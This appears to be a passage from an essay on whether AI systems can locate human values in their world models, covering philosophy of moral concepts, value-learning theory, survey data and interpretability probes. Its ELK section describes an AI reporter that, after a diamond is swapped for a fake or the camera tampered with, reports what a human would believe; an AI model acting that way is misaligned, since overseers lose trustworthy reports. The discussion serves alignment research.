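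Suppose an AI has to predict which instruction manuals Ruth will read to the end. The AI can read a postcard and a 400-page manual equally easily, so how easy a manual is for the AI doesn't help it predict what she will do. It needs a variable for what *Ruth* finds easy. Similarly, to predict whether she would sign a form to withdraw her sister's feeding tube, the AI needs to represent where Ruth draws the line between living and dead, even if it has no line of its own.

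The participant who made this reply expected, as in the argument from deception, that an efficient predictor would represent people's values fairly explicitly. He was less confident that it would represent what people would come to value after more thought. He noticed he could form some idea of what his young cousin would care about as an adult, and found this useful.

Someone objected that what people say they value is often very different from what they pursue. He answered that a predictor needs to represent the stated values too, because people use them to understand themselves, which affects what they do. When someone tries to explain an ideal and gets it slightly wrong, knowing the ideal makes the mistake easier to predict. Similarly, a teacher who knows the right answer to a sum can better guess which wrong answers a class will give.

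The reply also answers one version of the objection that human values are a heap of drives. A critic thought that only a mind with the same drives would understand them, because they developed for choosing actions and not for making predictions. But anyone predicting people must still track those drives, however messy they are, just as a meteorologist has to deal with turbulence.

So having different values from people doesn't prevent a system from learning where they draw a boundary. This is a strong answer to the suggestion that human values would be invisible to an alien mind, but a weaker answer to the Schiavo case, for two reasons.

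One reason is that a predictor gains little accuracy from getting rare cases right. Suppose a system's concept of what Ruth counts as alive matches hers in all but one of every 100,000 cases it has to predict. Correcting the remaining error would only raise its accuracy from 99.999% to 100%. But if new technology makes that kind of case common, the neglected part of the boundary may come to matter most.

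The other reason is that people may not have drawn the boundary yet. A system could try to predict what they would decide after arguing about it, but the result might depend on which side speaks first. If people would conclude that a patient is alive in 60% of possible debates and dead in the other 40%, a perfect predictor would report those percentages, and there would still be no boundary for it to find. Someone would have to decide which debates count, and people disagree about that too.

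### Whether an outsider can see cruelty

Philosophers had been arguing about a closely related question for decades. They agree that two things can differ evaluatively only if they also differ in some way we can describe without evaluating them. If one act is cruel and another isn't, for example, they might differ in what someone did, what they knew or how much it hurt. Philosophers call this *supervenience*. It may seem to imply that all cruel acts share something we could describe in neutral terms.

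The philosopher John McDowell denied in 1981 that this follows. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes his argument that however many examples we list, the evaluative word may be the only way to group just those things together. Someone who didn't understand the word would then be unable to tell which new cases it applies to. This idea is called *shapelessness*, because cruel acts, for example, would have no shape visible from outside the evaluative outlook.

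In Margaret Little's examples, which Väyrynen also quotes, kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not. An outsider who defined cruelty as causing pain would wrongly include the doctor. If the outsider added "without a medical purpose", the definition would still wrongly include football coaches and tattooists. Simon Kirchin gives the example of refusing a child chocolate. This can be unkind, but it is kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has also just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate is kinder after all. Kirchin sees no reason why such complications should ever end.

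Debbie Roberts argues that if there were a neutral pattern behind an evaluative word, an outsider could learn to imitate the people who use it without ever engaging with their evaluations. She finds this implausible, and thinks the best explanation is that no such pattern exists.

Väyrynen distinguishes two claims. The weaker one is that the *meaning* of "cruel" contains no neutral description of cruel acts. The stronger one, known as shapelessness, is that the acts themselves share no neutral feature, even one that would take long investigation to discover. Only the stronger claim would prevent an outsider from eventually learning to identify cruel acts by a neutral feature, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell himself claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it.

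Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness isn't unique to values. It may be impossible to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the idea of pain. The concepts biologists use to describe the structure of organisms may also have no equivalent in the language of genes or molecules. Knocking out a gene may make no difference to how an animal develops, because other genes do the same job, while removing a small group of cells may be disastrous. Students still learn these structural concepts, so if Väyrynen is right, shapelessness alone is no reason to think that values are harder to learn than anatomy.

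McDowell's outsider is also more isolated than a system that has to predict people. The outsider neither has the concept nor tries to engage with the concerns behind it. A system trained on human writing has processed millions of uses of "cruel", along with people's reasons for using the word and for taking it back. If McDowell is right, we should expect a system that learned only from neutral descriptions of acts to fail on new cases. We have much less reason to expect failure from a system that models what insiders care about, even if it doesn't care about the same things. It is harder to say whether someone can fully grasp an outlook without being moved by it at all, and McDowell's admirers may doubt it.

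### Learning a word from finitely many cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with how ordinary facts change our moral judgements. We think someone acted wrongly when we learn that she broke a promise, change our minds when we learn that she did it to save a life, and return to our first opinion when we learn that many more people died as a result.

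Their main argument is about learning. We learn a word like "wrong" from a limited number of examples, yet once we have seen enough of them, we can apply it to new cases. They think the best explanation is that the examples have something in common and that we have picked it up.

The standard counterexample is Wittgenstein's discussion of games. Chess and tennis have winners, tennis and throwing a ball against a wall use a ball, and throwing a ball and skipping take physical skill, but no feature is common to all four. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's reply that the games still share the property of having at least one of these features, which they call a disjunctive commonality. These three features are too simple to pick out games, since elections have winners and surgery takes physical skill, so a realistic list would have to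 be far longer and more exact.

Tsu reports an objection from Jay Garfield that starts from the same fact about human limits. If finite people learn the pattern, it ought to be short and clear enough for them to learn, and somebody should have written it down by now. Nobody has done so, even for "game". Tsu concludes that we can remain sceptical until the pattern's defenders explain how people learn something too complex to state.

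This objection is not very strong, because a finite learner can acquire a pattern that it can't put into words. People recognise faces and speak grammatically without being able to state the rules they follow. Neural networks now apply words like "game" to new cases very well, though nobody can write down what they have learned.

A better objection is that our ability to extend a pattern to new cases doesn't show where the pattern comes from. Suppose that a hundred children hear the same thirty examples of cruelty and then agree about a thirty-first. They may agree because the examples share a feature that any learner would notice, or because the children have similar brains, feel pain in similar ways and dislike being left out. A different kind of learner could hear the same thirty examples and judge new cases differently without making any logical mistake, as with the table of smiles.

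Jackson, Pettit and Smith could accept this and still keep their pattern. Facts about how people feel and react are ordinary facts, so a description of cruelty could mention them. Cruelty may have no simple description C(x) based on the act x alone, but it may well have a description C(x, m) that also takes human minds m as an input. On their view, an outsider can therefore learn the category, but may need to study people as closely as the acts. The argument puts no limit on how long the description would be.

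### Goodness as a cluster that holds itself together

The philosopher Richard Boyd offered a different account in his 1988 essay "How to Be a Moral Realist". He started from biological species, whose members form a cluster, like the birds in Yudkowsky's example. Causes such as interbreeding and a common environment keep their features occurring together. Boyd called this a homeostatic property cluster, after the processes that keep a body's temperature steady.

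Boyd thought that goodness was a cluster of the same sort. People need friendship, love, health, intellectual and artistic activity, and control over their own lives. Under favourable conditions, these goods support one another. Someone with friends is more likely to recover from an illness, and someone in good health finds it easier to keep friends. Customs and institutions, such as education and mutual respect, help hold the cluster together. On his view, goodness consists in these goods and the mechanisms that unite them.

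This account is the most encouraging for an outsider. A naturalist can find out what badgers are like, and what keeps them that way, without being a badger or wishing badgers well. Similarly, a system with no concern for people could discover which goods sustain each other in human lives. It could also test its conclusions by predicting how someone's health would change after she lost her friends.

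Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, critics of Boyd, described an imaginary planet where a different set of properties governs how people use the word "good". On Boyd's theory, "good" would mean something else there. Horgan and Timmons think we would see the planet's people as disagreeing with us about what is good. If they are right, an outsider who correctly described the human cluster would know what tends to go together in human lives, but would not know from this alone that anyone ought to pursue it. This matters less to engineers who only want an AI to serve human beings than it does to philosophers, because the engineers are looking for the human cluster.

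The more practical difficulty is that a cluster has a clear edge only while the mechanisms that hold it together work. Boyd accepted that some borderline cases would remain whatever else we discovered. Take the word "alive". A beating heart, breathing and consciousness normally depend on one another, and for most of history a person who lost one of them soon lost the rest, so nobody needed to say which mattered most. With a feeding tube, a body can go on breathing for fifteen years after the person has stopped responding to anyone.

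According to a comment on *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, when new cases appear on one side of a cluster, people have to debate whether they count, and any answer adds information that the old concept didn't contain. Until now, such cases have arrived slowly enough for courts and families to argue about them one at a time. A superintelligent system could produce them much faster, perhaps by copying minds or by giving people pleasures unrelated to their health or friendships.

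## Which pattern in the model counts as human values

If a system could predict how people would settle every new case of this kind, its engineers could search its world model for the part that represents human values. They would probably find several parts that fit that description, and those parts would often lead to different recommendations.

### Five readings of one smoker's values

Ruth's brother Frank has smoked twenty cigarettes a day for thirty years, and he says he wants to quit. A good model of Frank could contain at least five patterns that someone might call his values.

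| Reading | What it covers | What it contains in Frank's case | What a system pursuing it might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated values | What he says he cares about | He wants to quit | Throw his cigarettes away |
| Revealed preferences | What his choices favour | He buys a packet every morning, even in heavy rain | Keep him supplied |
| Reflective values | What he would endorse if he knew the facts and had time to think | He would probably quit, but he might decide that the pleasure is worth the risk | Help him quit, or leave him alone |
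| Social norms | What the people around him expect | He shouldn't smoke near children, and nobody should nag a grown man | Send him outside |
| Approval | What he will agree to when asked | A cigarette at breakfast, or a nicotine patch after a coughing fit | Choose the right moment to ask |

Each pattern helps predict something different. Frank's stated values predict what he will tell his doctor, and his revealed preferences predict what will be in his coat pocket. His reflective values help predict whether he would be grateful a year after someone helped him quit. A system able to deceive Frank would therefore have a reason to represent all five, but this doesn't show which one engineers should look for.

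Economics and decision theory mostly work with preferences revealed by choices. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that this leaves out too much. A drug addict can want a drug and also want not to want it, and a ranking of his choices does not capture the second desire. In one test for young children, a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, even though they understand they will get the tray with two. Someone who inferred their preferences from these choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

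Sotala also cites evidence that wanting something and liking it depend on separate processes in the brain. Frank may crave his fifteenth cigarette of the day and get no pleasure from it. Sotala tentatively gives more weight to liking, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. He suggests that our values are concepts that summarise situations in which we have felt rewarded, so we come to care about those situations for their own sake. On this view, Frank might value the cigarette he enjoys with his coffee but not the fifteenth.

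A person's reflective values differ most clearly from his present wants when he has a fact wrong. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, a man smokes only because he falsely believes it hardly affects his health. Suppose, using invented figures, that he values the pleasure of smoking at 10 and a serious illness at −100. If he thinks smoking raises his chance of illness by 1 percentage point, smoking is worth 10 − 100 × 0.01 = 9 to him. If it really raises the chance by 30 points, it would be worth −20 to him once he knew. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should buy him cigarettes. Frank's case is harder because he already knows the risks.

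### Three accounts that fit the same behaviour

Armstrong claims that behaviour alone can't separate a person's wants from his mistakes, and collecting more data about Frank wouldn't solve that problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) sets out the reason formally.

They divide a person into two parts. The *reward function* R gives each act in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The *planner* p is everything that turns those wants into acts, including the person's intelligence, habits and biases. Together they produce a *policy* π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation:

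p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, π. It can predict the person perfectly, so watching for longer would teach it nothing. The only remaining task is to work backwards from π to the planner p and the reward function R.

Here are three answers for Frank at breakfast, when he can either light a cigarette or leave the packet alone.

| Account of Frank | Reward for lighting up | Reward for leaving it | How he chooses | What he does |
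|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the act with the highest reward | Lights up |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the act with the lowest reward | Lights up |
| Habit only | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed list of habits and ignores rewards | Lights up |

We can extend all three accounts to the rest of Frank's life. For the rational account, we give a reward of 1 to whatever he does in each situation and 0 to everything else. For the anti-rational account, we negate every reward. The accounts also cover speech, because telling a doctor "I want to quit" is one of the things Frank does. The rational account treats that statement as something he wanted to say.

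Most of us would give a fourth account, in which Frank wants his health more than his cigarettes and addiction makes him act against that wish. This account also has an opposite, in which he wants to ruin his health and is bad at getting what he wants. To construct it, we reverse all his wants and also reverse the way he turns wants into acts. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so the two reversals cancel out:

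(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a thing's simplicity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps.

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by running one on the other. So K(π) is at most slightly greater than K(p, R), whichever account we start from.
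2. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the three accounts in the table with a few more lines of code. So none of those accounts is much longer than π.
3. It follows that no account of Frank, however sensible, can be much simpler than the three in the table.

The sensible account is probably much longer, because it has to specify every human bias. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, changes how much people then offer for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of human error would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but don't prove it. Even if they were wrong, simplicity would not single out the sensible account, because the opposite account needs only two more minus signs.

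The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account was a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable language, in which short programs can carry out the basic steps above. They also find that the problem remains under measures of simplicity that count a program's running time.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with two theories of physics that always make the same predictions. Which theory a physicist uses makes no practical difference, but the choice between opposite accounts of Frank matters a great deal, because it determines whether an AI would help him quit smoking or help him ruin his lungs.

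Engineers may be able to examine more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat it, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. She calls in both cases, even though she wants opposite outcomes. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%.

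This supports looking for values inside a system's model of people, since a model that predicted Alice by copying how she thinks would contain one of these procedures. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading the code helps only if a variable called "chance of winning" really stands for the chance of winning, and neither brains nor neural networks have labelled variables.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

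People constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions beyond observation and a preference for simplicity. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data would be sufficient to infer the rest.

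In Frank's case, though, two assumptions that sensible people make about smokers lead to different conclusions. One is that a choice is a mistake if the person regularly regrets it, which implies that Frank wants to quit. The other is that nobody makes the same mistake every morning for thirty years, which implies that he wants to smoke.

A system trained on human writing has an advantage here, because it has learned to predict people's judgements about who was mistaken and what they really wanted. Trusting these judgements would still be a normative assumption, but a much shorter one to state than a theory of human error. The main difficulty is that the judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Even one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

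De Font-Reaulx's claim that values have a rational structure offers another way to narrow the choice. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, a simple learning program might infer that she enjoys being vaccinated and offer her another injection. If the program also models her belief that vaccines prevent flu, it can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and so would want to know if her office mate had a fever. De Font-Reaulx objects that the usual way of representing wants, as a single number for each outcome, loses this information. It can represent that Miriam values the vaccination, but not that she values it as a way to avoid flu.

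The reasons behind people's values matter most when circumstances change. Sotala gives the example of an American legal tradition that a landowner also owned the air above the land, to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes made this unworkable, since every flight would have been a trespass. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and it made flying possible. Someone who knew that people favoured unlimited ownership, but not why, couldn't have worked out that the change would be acceptable.

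If we go by behaviour alone, this structure doesn't defeat Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because an anti-rational Miriam who wanted flu and always chose the worst means of getting it would have a structure just as orderly. The claim that people mostly choose means that suit their ends is itself a normative assumption, but it is a very plausible one, and de Font-Reaulx supports it with neuroscientific evidence that brains calculate expected value. The assumption works best for people like Miriam, whose wants and choices fit together, and helps less with Frank, whose smoking conflicts with much else that he cares about.

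### What a person would say

Engineers who rely on people's judgements to pick out the pattern for human values may instead pick one that predicts those judgements, and this mistake is unusually hard to rule out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the difficulty with an imaginary building that protects a diamond.

An AI controls the building's defences. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI chooses actions that lead to videos people like. Some of those actions are too complicated for people to follow. The AI might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. The predictor presumably represents what has really happened, since it can forecast what the camera will show later. So the engineers add another part, a *reporter*, which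 uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents about the room into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

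| What happens | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its stand | It is there | It is there |
| A thief carries it off in front of the camera | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | It is gone | It is there |

The engineers can't use the third case in training, because they would label it wrongly. The two reporters give the same answers in the other cases, so training doesn't obviously favour the translator. If people make mistakes in labelling, training will favour the simulator. Suppose they label 1,000 videos and get 10 wrong. A perfect translator would match 990 of the labels, while a perfect simulator would match all 1,000.

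The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a possible remedy, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's internal state changes. The simulator's answers should vary less than the translator's because they depend only on what a person can see. But a simulator could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that would fit the video, and describe that one. Its answers would then vary a lot without being any more truthful.

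What Frank will agree to when asked is harder to distinguish from what he would endorse on reflection than the other readings are. The two differ mainly when he is misinformed, in a hurry or influenced by a persuasive speaker, and the people labelling the examples may well be misled in the same cases. His habits, by contrast, conflict with his stated wish every morning, so a few examples are enough to tell those two apart. A system able to deceive people also needs to predict what they will conclude, so it would already contain most of what a human simulator requires. Developers who train language models on people's ratings are also rewarding what people approve of.

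The comparison between diamonds and values is inexact because Christiano and his co-authors deliberately chose questions with a plain factual answer. Frank's opinion doesn't affect whether a diamond is on its stand, but it has a lot to do with what he values. A reporter's prediction of what Frank would say after learning every relevant fact, with nobody pressing him, might be very close to his reflective values. A prediction of what he would say after watching a video the system chose for him would be much less useful.

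### Steiner's view and Wentworth's answer

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, thinks there is no single true set of human values to find, so none of these patterns would be the uniquely right one. In his view, there are only models of people at different levels of detail, and people have somewhat different wants in each model.

Steiner compares this to approximating π with a fraction. The number 3 is easy to remember but wrong by about 0.14. The fraction 22/7 is wrong by about 0.001, and 355/113 is closer still but harder to remember. No fraction equals π exactly, and the best choice depends on how much accuracy we need. Steiner says that values involve an enormous number of these trade-offs.

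He uses himself as an example. If an AI looked for his values in whatever model predicted the world best, he expects it would find strange things, such as "Charlie wants to emit CO2". His body produces carbon dioxide all day, and if he holds his breath, the urge to breathe out grows until he does. A detailed model of his body might represent this in much the same way as his efforts to get lunch, though few of us would say that he values emitting carbon dioxide.

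Steiner concludes that an AI may have to describe a person's values in a special vocabulary that makes ordinary human concepts simple, even though it gives worse predictions. This challenges the proposal's assumption that a system with a better model of people must be a better place to look for their values. Frank can also be described at different levels. A chemist might describe him as a body that keeps its nicotine within a certain range, a shopkeeper as a customer who wants the same brand every day, and his sister as a man who wants to see his grandchildren grow up.

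Wentworth agreed that we can describe a person as wanting different things at different levels of description, but denied that this leaves "human values" without a definite meaning. He imagined building a robot and writing its goal into its code. Someone studying its circuits might describe it as pursuing other goals, but "the goal I wrote into the robot" would still refer to one thing, because the level of description is part of the concept.

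Steiner objected that the concept of a tree has unclear cases, such as an acorn, a seedling, or a fallen log without its bark, and expected people from different cultures to disagree about them. Wentworth replied that a concept can be precise even if some of its cases are unclear. For example, if some measurements form a bell curve with a mean of 3.55 and a variance of 2.08, it may be unclear whether a measurement of 7 belongs to the group, but the mean and variance are still exact. Similarly, "What does Frank want?" may sometimes have no definite answer, and a correct account of his values would reflect that. Wentworth added that people revise their ideas about their own values as they learn. He thought the target should be the pattern they are moving towards, not their current rough picture of it.

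Steiner wasn't satisfied, because he saw no unique way to match what people say to patterns in the world. If someone would call logs trees in one context but refuse to in another, for example, we could say they have one fuzzy concept or two related ones. He also described a circular problem, in which checking that a method learns human values well requires a standard for "well", and that standard seems to depend on human values already. Another participant pointed out that the bell curve takes for granted which things to measure and how.

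Wentworth's answer works well for fuzzy edges. It helps less with the five readings, because each of them could be a precise pattern with a few unclear cases. The robot example works because an engineer wrote the goal down and can refer to that piece of code. Nobody wrote Frank's goals down, so we have to say which of several patterns we mean. Steiner's example is most worrying if a system has to search for values automatically, in its own vocabulary. A system that has learned from human writing also has the ordinary vocabulary of wants, which people rarely use to describe breathing out.

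### How much people agree

The smoker example involves only one person. Even if engineers chose a reading of that person's values, they would still have to decide whose values to look for. How much that choice matters depends on how far people agree.

The largest collection of evidence comes from *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Its website showed visitors a self-driving car that couldn't avoid killing someone and asked whether the car should swerve or stay on course. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The accidents varied nine factors, including the number of victims and their age, sex and social status. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Nearly half a million visitors also gave personal details, and differences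 in age, sex, education, income, politics or religion didn't reverse any of the nine preferences.

Awad and his colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern cluster, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia;
- a Southern cluster, which *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* describes as broadly Central and South America and places once under French leadership.

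People in all three clusters shared the main preferences but gave them different weights. Those in the Western cluster, for example, were much more likely to strongly favour saving the greater number. A later survey, *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, found a similar contrast, with respondents in Japan having a much stronger preference for protecting pedestrians than those in the UK.

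The experiment also shows how two readings can conflict for whole populations. Visitors' choices strongly favoured the young, but the German government's ethics commission had ruled in 2017 that such cars must not discriminate by age. According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that the website contradicted people's well-documented preference for equal treatment, and designed a version that let people choose equal treatment. Without that option, someone who thinks age shouldn't matter still has to save either the old man or the girl, and the website records a preference about age. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* mentions another survey in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and brake, whether or not that produced the best result. People's approval seems to depend heavily on the choices they are given.

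A follow-up, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), collected 70,000 people's answers to an older set of dilemmas, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone sacrifices one person. On average across countries, 81% would divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one worker. The figure fell to 72% when that worker's body was needed to stop the trolley, and to 51% when someone had to push a large man off a footbridge. The order of the three dilemmas by support was the same in every country, but the percentages varied a lot, especially for the footbridge.

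These samples don't represent humanity very well. The participants had found the website themselves, and Awad and his colleagues estimate that a third of those in the follow-up were young, college-educated men. If young graduates in different countries resemble each other more than the rest of their populations do, the true differences between countries could be larger than the samples show.

Dilemmas about killing strangers cover only a small part of what people care about. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz studied a wider range and proposed ten basic values, including security, tradition, power, pleasure, and concern for people close to us. He arranged them in a circle, so that neighbours, such as tradition and security, tend to go together, while opposites, such as power and concern for everyone's welfare, tend to conflict. Surveys in dozens of countries have found roughly this arrangement,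 and he and his colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. But people differ greatly in which values they put first.

PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* describes a similar result from a separate questionnaire about moral concerns, given to 3,902 people in 19 nations. The questions grouped together in much the same way across populations, but the answers differed between cultures, most of all on purity.

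This pattern of agreement fits Wentworth's distinction between the things people value and the values themselves. A system could learn one set of concerns that covers nearly everybody, but engineers would still have to specify whose weighting of those concerns to use. Averaging the weightings, an obvious option, can produce a result that suits nobody. If half a town wants the shops open on Sundays and the other half wants them shut, an average might open them until noon.

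Language models may already blur moral differences between cultures. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with large surveys of national populations. The model's answers varied with the language, but they didn't preserve the moral differences between nations. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, reports that language models fail to represent the moral outlooks of different cultures. Both studies examined models' answers, and a model may represent more variety internally than its answers show.

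## What has been found inside language models

Researchers can record a language model's activations while it reads about right and wrong, and look for representations that its answers don't reveal. Suppose a model reads that Ruth told her daughter she was perfectly well on the day before an operation. Its activations might reflect at least three things:

- *people's values*, such as how most readers would judge the lie;
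- *the character the model plays*, usually a helpful assistant, who might refuse to help with such a lie;
- *the model's own preferences*, if it has any, about what happens to Ruth.

If the argument from deception is right, a model should have a representation of people's values. But the most striking experiments concern the character, and a model could have a compact representation of a character without having a compact representation of values.

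### Directions for moral concerns

*Representation Engineering* (2023) strongly influenced the search for moral concepts in activations. It looked for patterns that represent honesty, fairness, harmlessness, utility and other concepts. Its basic unit of study was these patterns rather than single neurons, and it used them both to read a model's state and to change its behaviour. More recent work examines how the directions for different moral concepts relate to each other.

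Much of this work borrows from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that people's moral judgements draw on separate concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. A network would represent all six along one direction if it detected only whether a text is morally loaded, and at right angles to one another if it had six unrelated concepts.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured these angles in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. The dataset for each concern contained 40 pairs of sentences, and each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar topic, length and structure. A probe trained on 32 of the pairs gave the direction for that concern. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means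 they are at right angles.

| Six directions compared with one another | Average cosine | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concerns, each with its own neutral sentences | 0.26 | 75° |
| Non-moral concepts such as tense and topic, by the same method | 0.013 | 89° |
| Non-moral concepts, all with one shared set of neutral sentences | 0.53 | 58° |

The moral directions overlap, but they are far from being a single direction. If six directions all have a cosine of *c* with one another, the axis they share accounts for (1 + 5*c*)/6 of their variation. Here that is about 38%, compared with 17% for unrelated directions. The last row shows that a careless choice of comparison sentences can make unrelated concepts appear more unified than the moral ones. The shared part also may not be moral, because moral sentences tend to be emotional and Reblitz-Richardson did not test a matching set of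 emotional sentences with no moral content.

The angles were similar in a 7-billion-parameter model and in another with a different design. But when a program grouped the larger model's activations without seeing the labels, the groups barely matched the six concerns, scoring 0.032 where a perfect match scores about 1. So a probe can distinguish care from loyalty, but the activations mostly vary in other ways.

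Reblitz-Richardson also recalculated the directions from a separate, published set of moral scenarios, and the results are more worrying for anyone hoping to find a single direction for care. The care directions from the two sets had a cosine similarity of only 0.19, and the authority directions 0.07. Within either set, the directions for different concerns were more similar than that. With five scenarios per concern, much of the mismatch may be noise, but engineers using different sets would still have found rather different directions.

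Human values also include how people weigh these concerns when they conflict. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 300 dilemmas with the help of a language model. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because the proper procedure would take hours. For each pair of concerns, a probe found a direction that separated the dilemmas from neutral text. On average, the directions for the two concerns in the dilemmas accounted for about 12% of that direction, compared with about 4% for mismatched pairs. The remainder may partly represent the conflict itself, though Reblitz-Richardson thinks much of it arises because the dilemmas read like stories and the single-concern sentences don't. Either way, knowing the directions for care and authority gives little indication of which should take priority.

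Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They built a direction for each of five moral concerns, using about 200 scenarios per concern, and tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. Seven of the models had learned only to predict text. In all seven, each direction separated moral content from breaches of mere convention, though sometimes only slightly. A moral item outscored a conventional one at least 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Assistant training strengthened some directions and weakened others. For example, it made care easier to separate in one Llama model and all five concerns harder to separate in one Qwen model. The seven text-prediction models represented moral concerns without being trained as assistants, which is good evidence that the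 representation isn't merely part of the assistant character.

Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the models' activations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. Answers about basic values and political views also shifted in the ways psychologists would expect. One model represented care in parts, with separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

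### Whether one direction serves for different moral questions

If a model had a single scale from bad to good, a probe trained on one kind of moral question should work on the others. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) tested this in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using a benchmark with separate questions about duties, consequences, virtues, justice and common sense. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on duties got about 67% of the virtue questions right. A probe trained on common sense got about 51% of the justice questions right, which is hardly better than guessing, but its confidence stayed high.

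Further checks by Xu and colleagues undermine much of this seemingly good evidence for several partly connected moral concepts. When they reworded the questions without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions changed a great deal. Pushing a model's activations along the probes' directions affected whether it chose option A or option B, but didn't make its ethical answers more accurate. The probes had apparently learned, at least in part, how each section of the benchmark was phrased.

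*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports something similar for a direction that distinguishes rule-based reasoning from consequence-based reasoning. It averaged 96.7% accuracy on three of four sources left out of training. On questions rewritten to avoid the original templates, its accuracy fell to 59.4%, while a program that looked for keywords scored 75%. Two classifiers that relied on word counts fell to chance or below, so the direction did carry some information beyond the templates' wording. Still, the first test alone would have made it seem to capture a moral concept almost perfectly.

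Different learners might also draw different boundaries. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) took a Llama and a Qwen model, trained probes for ethical frameworks on one, and applied them to the other. Accuracy was between 32.5% and 47.6% lower than for probes trained on the second model itself. This drop is hard to interpret because two networks might represent the same concept along different axes, in which case a probe trained on one would miss it in the other.

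### Harm and refusal

Language models can represent harmfulness separately from refusal, even though developers train them to refuse harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the last word of a user's request, the models' activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, just before the reply, they clustered mainly by whether the model was about to refuse. A harmful request that the model went on to accept fell in the harmful cluster at the first point and in the accepted cluster at the second.

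Steering confirmed that the directions have different effects. The researchers gave the models harmless questions, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked whether each request could cause harm. The right answer is "No", which is also a kind of refusal. Adding the harm direction made the models more likely to answer "Yes", while adding the refusal direction tended to leave the answer at "No".

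The harm direction also varied more across types of risk than the refusal direction did. So in these models, the judgement about what hurts people, which is closer to their values, is represented less compactly than the assistant's behaviour.

### How a narrow fault spreads

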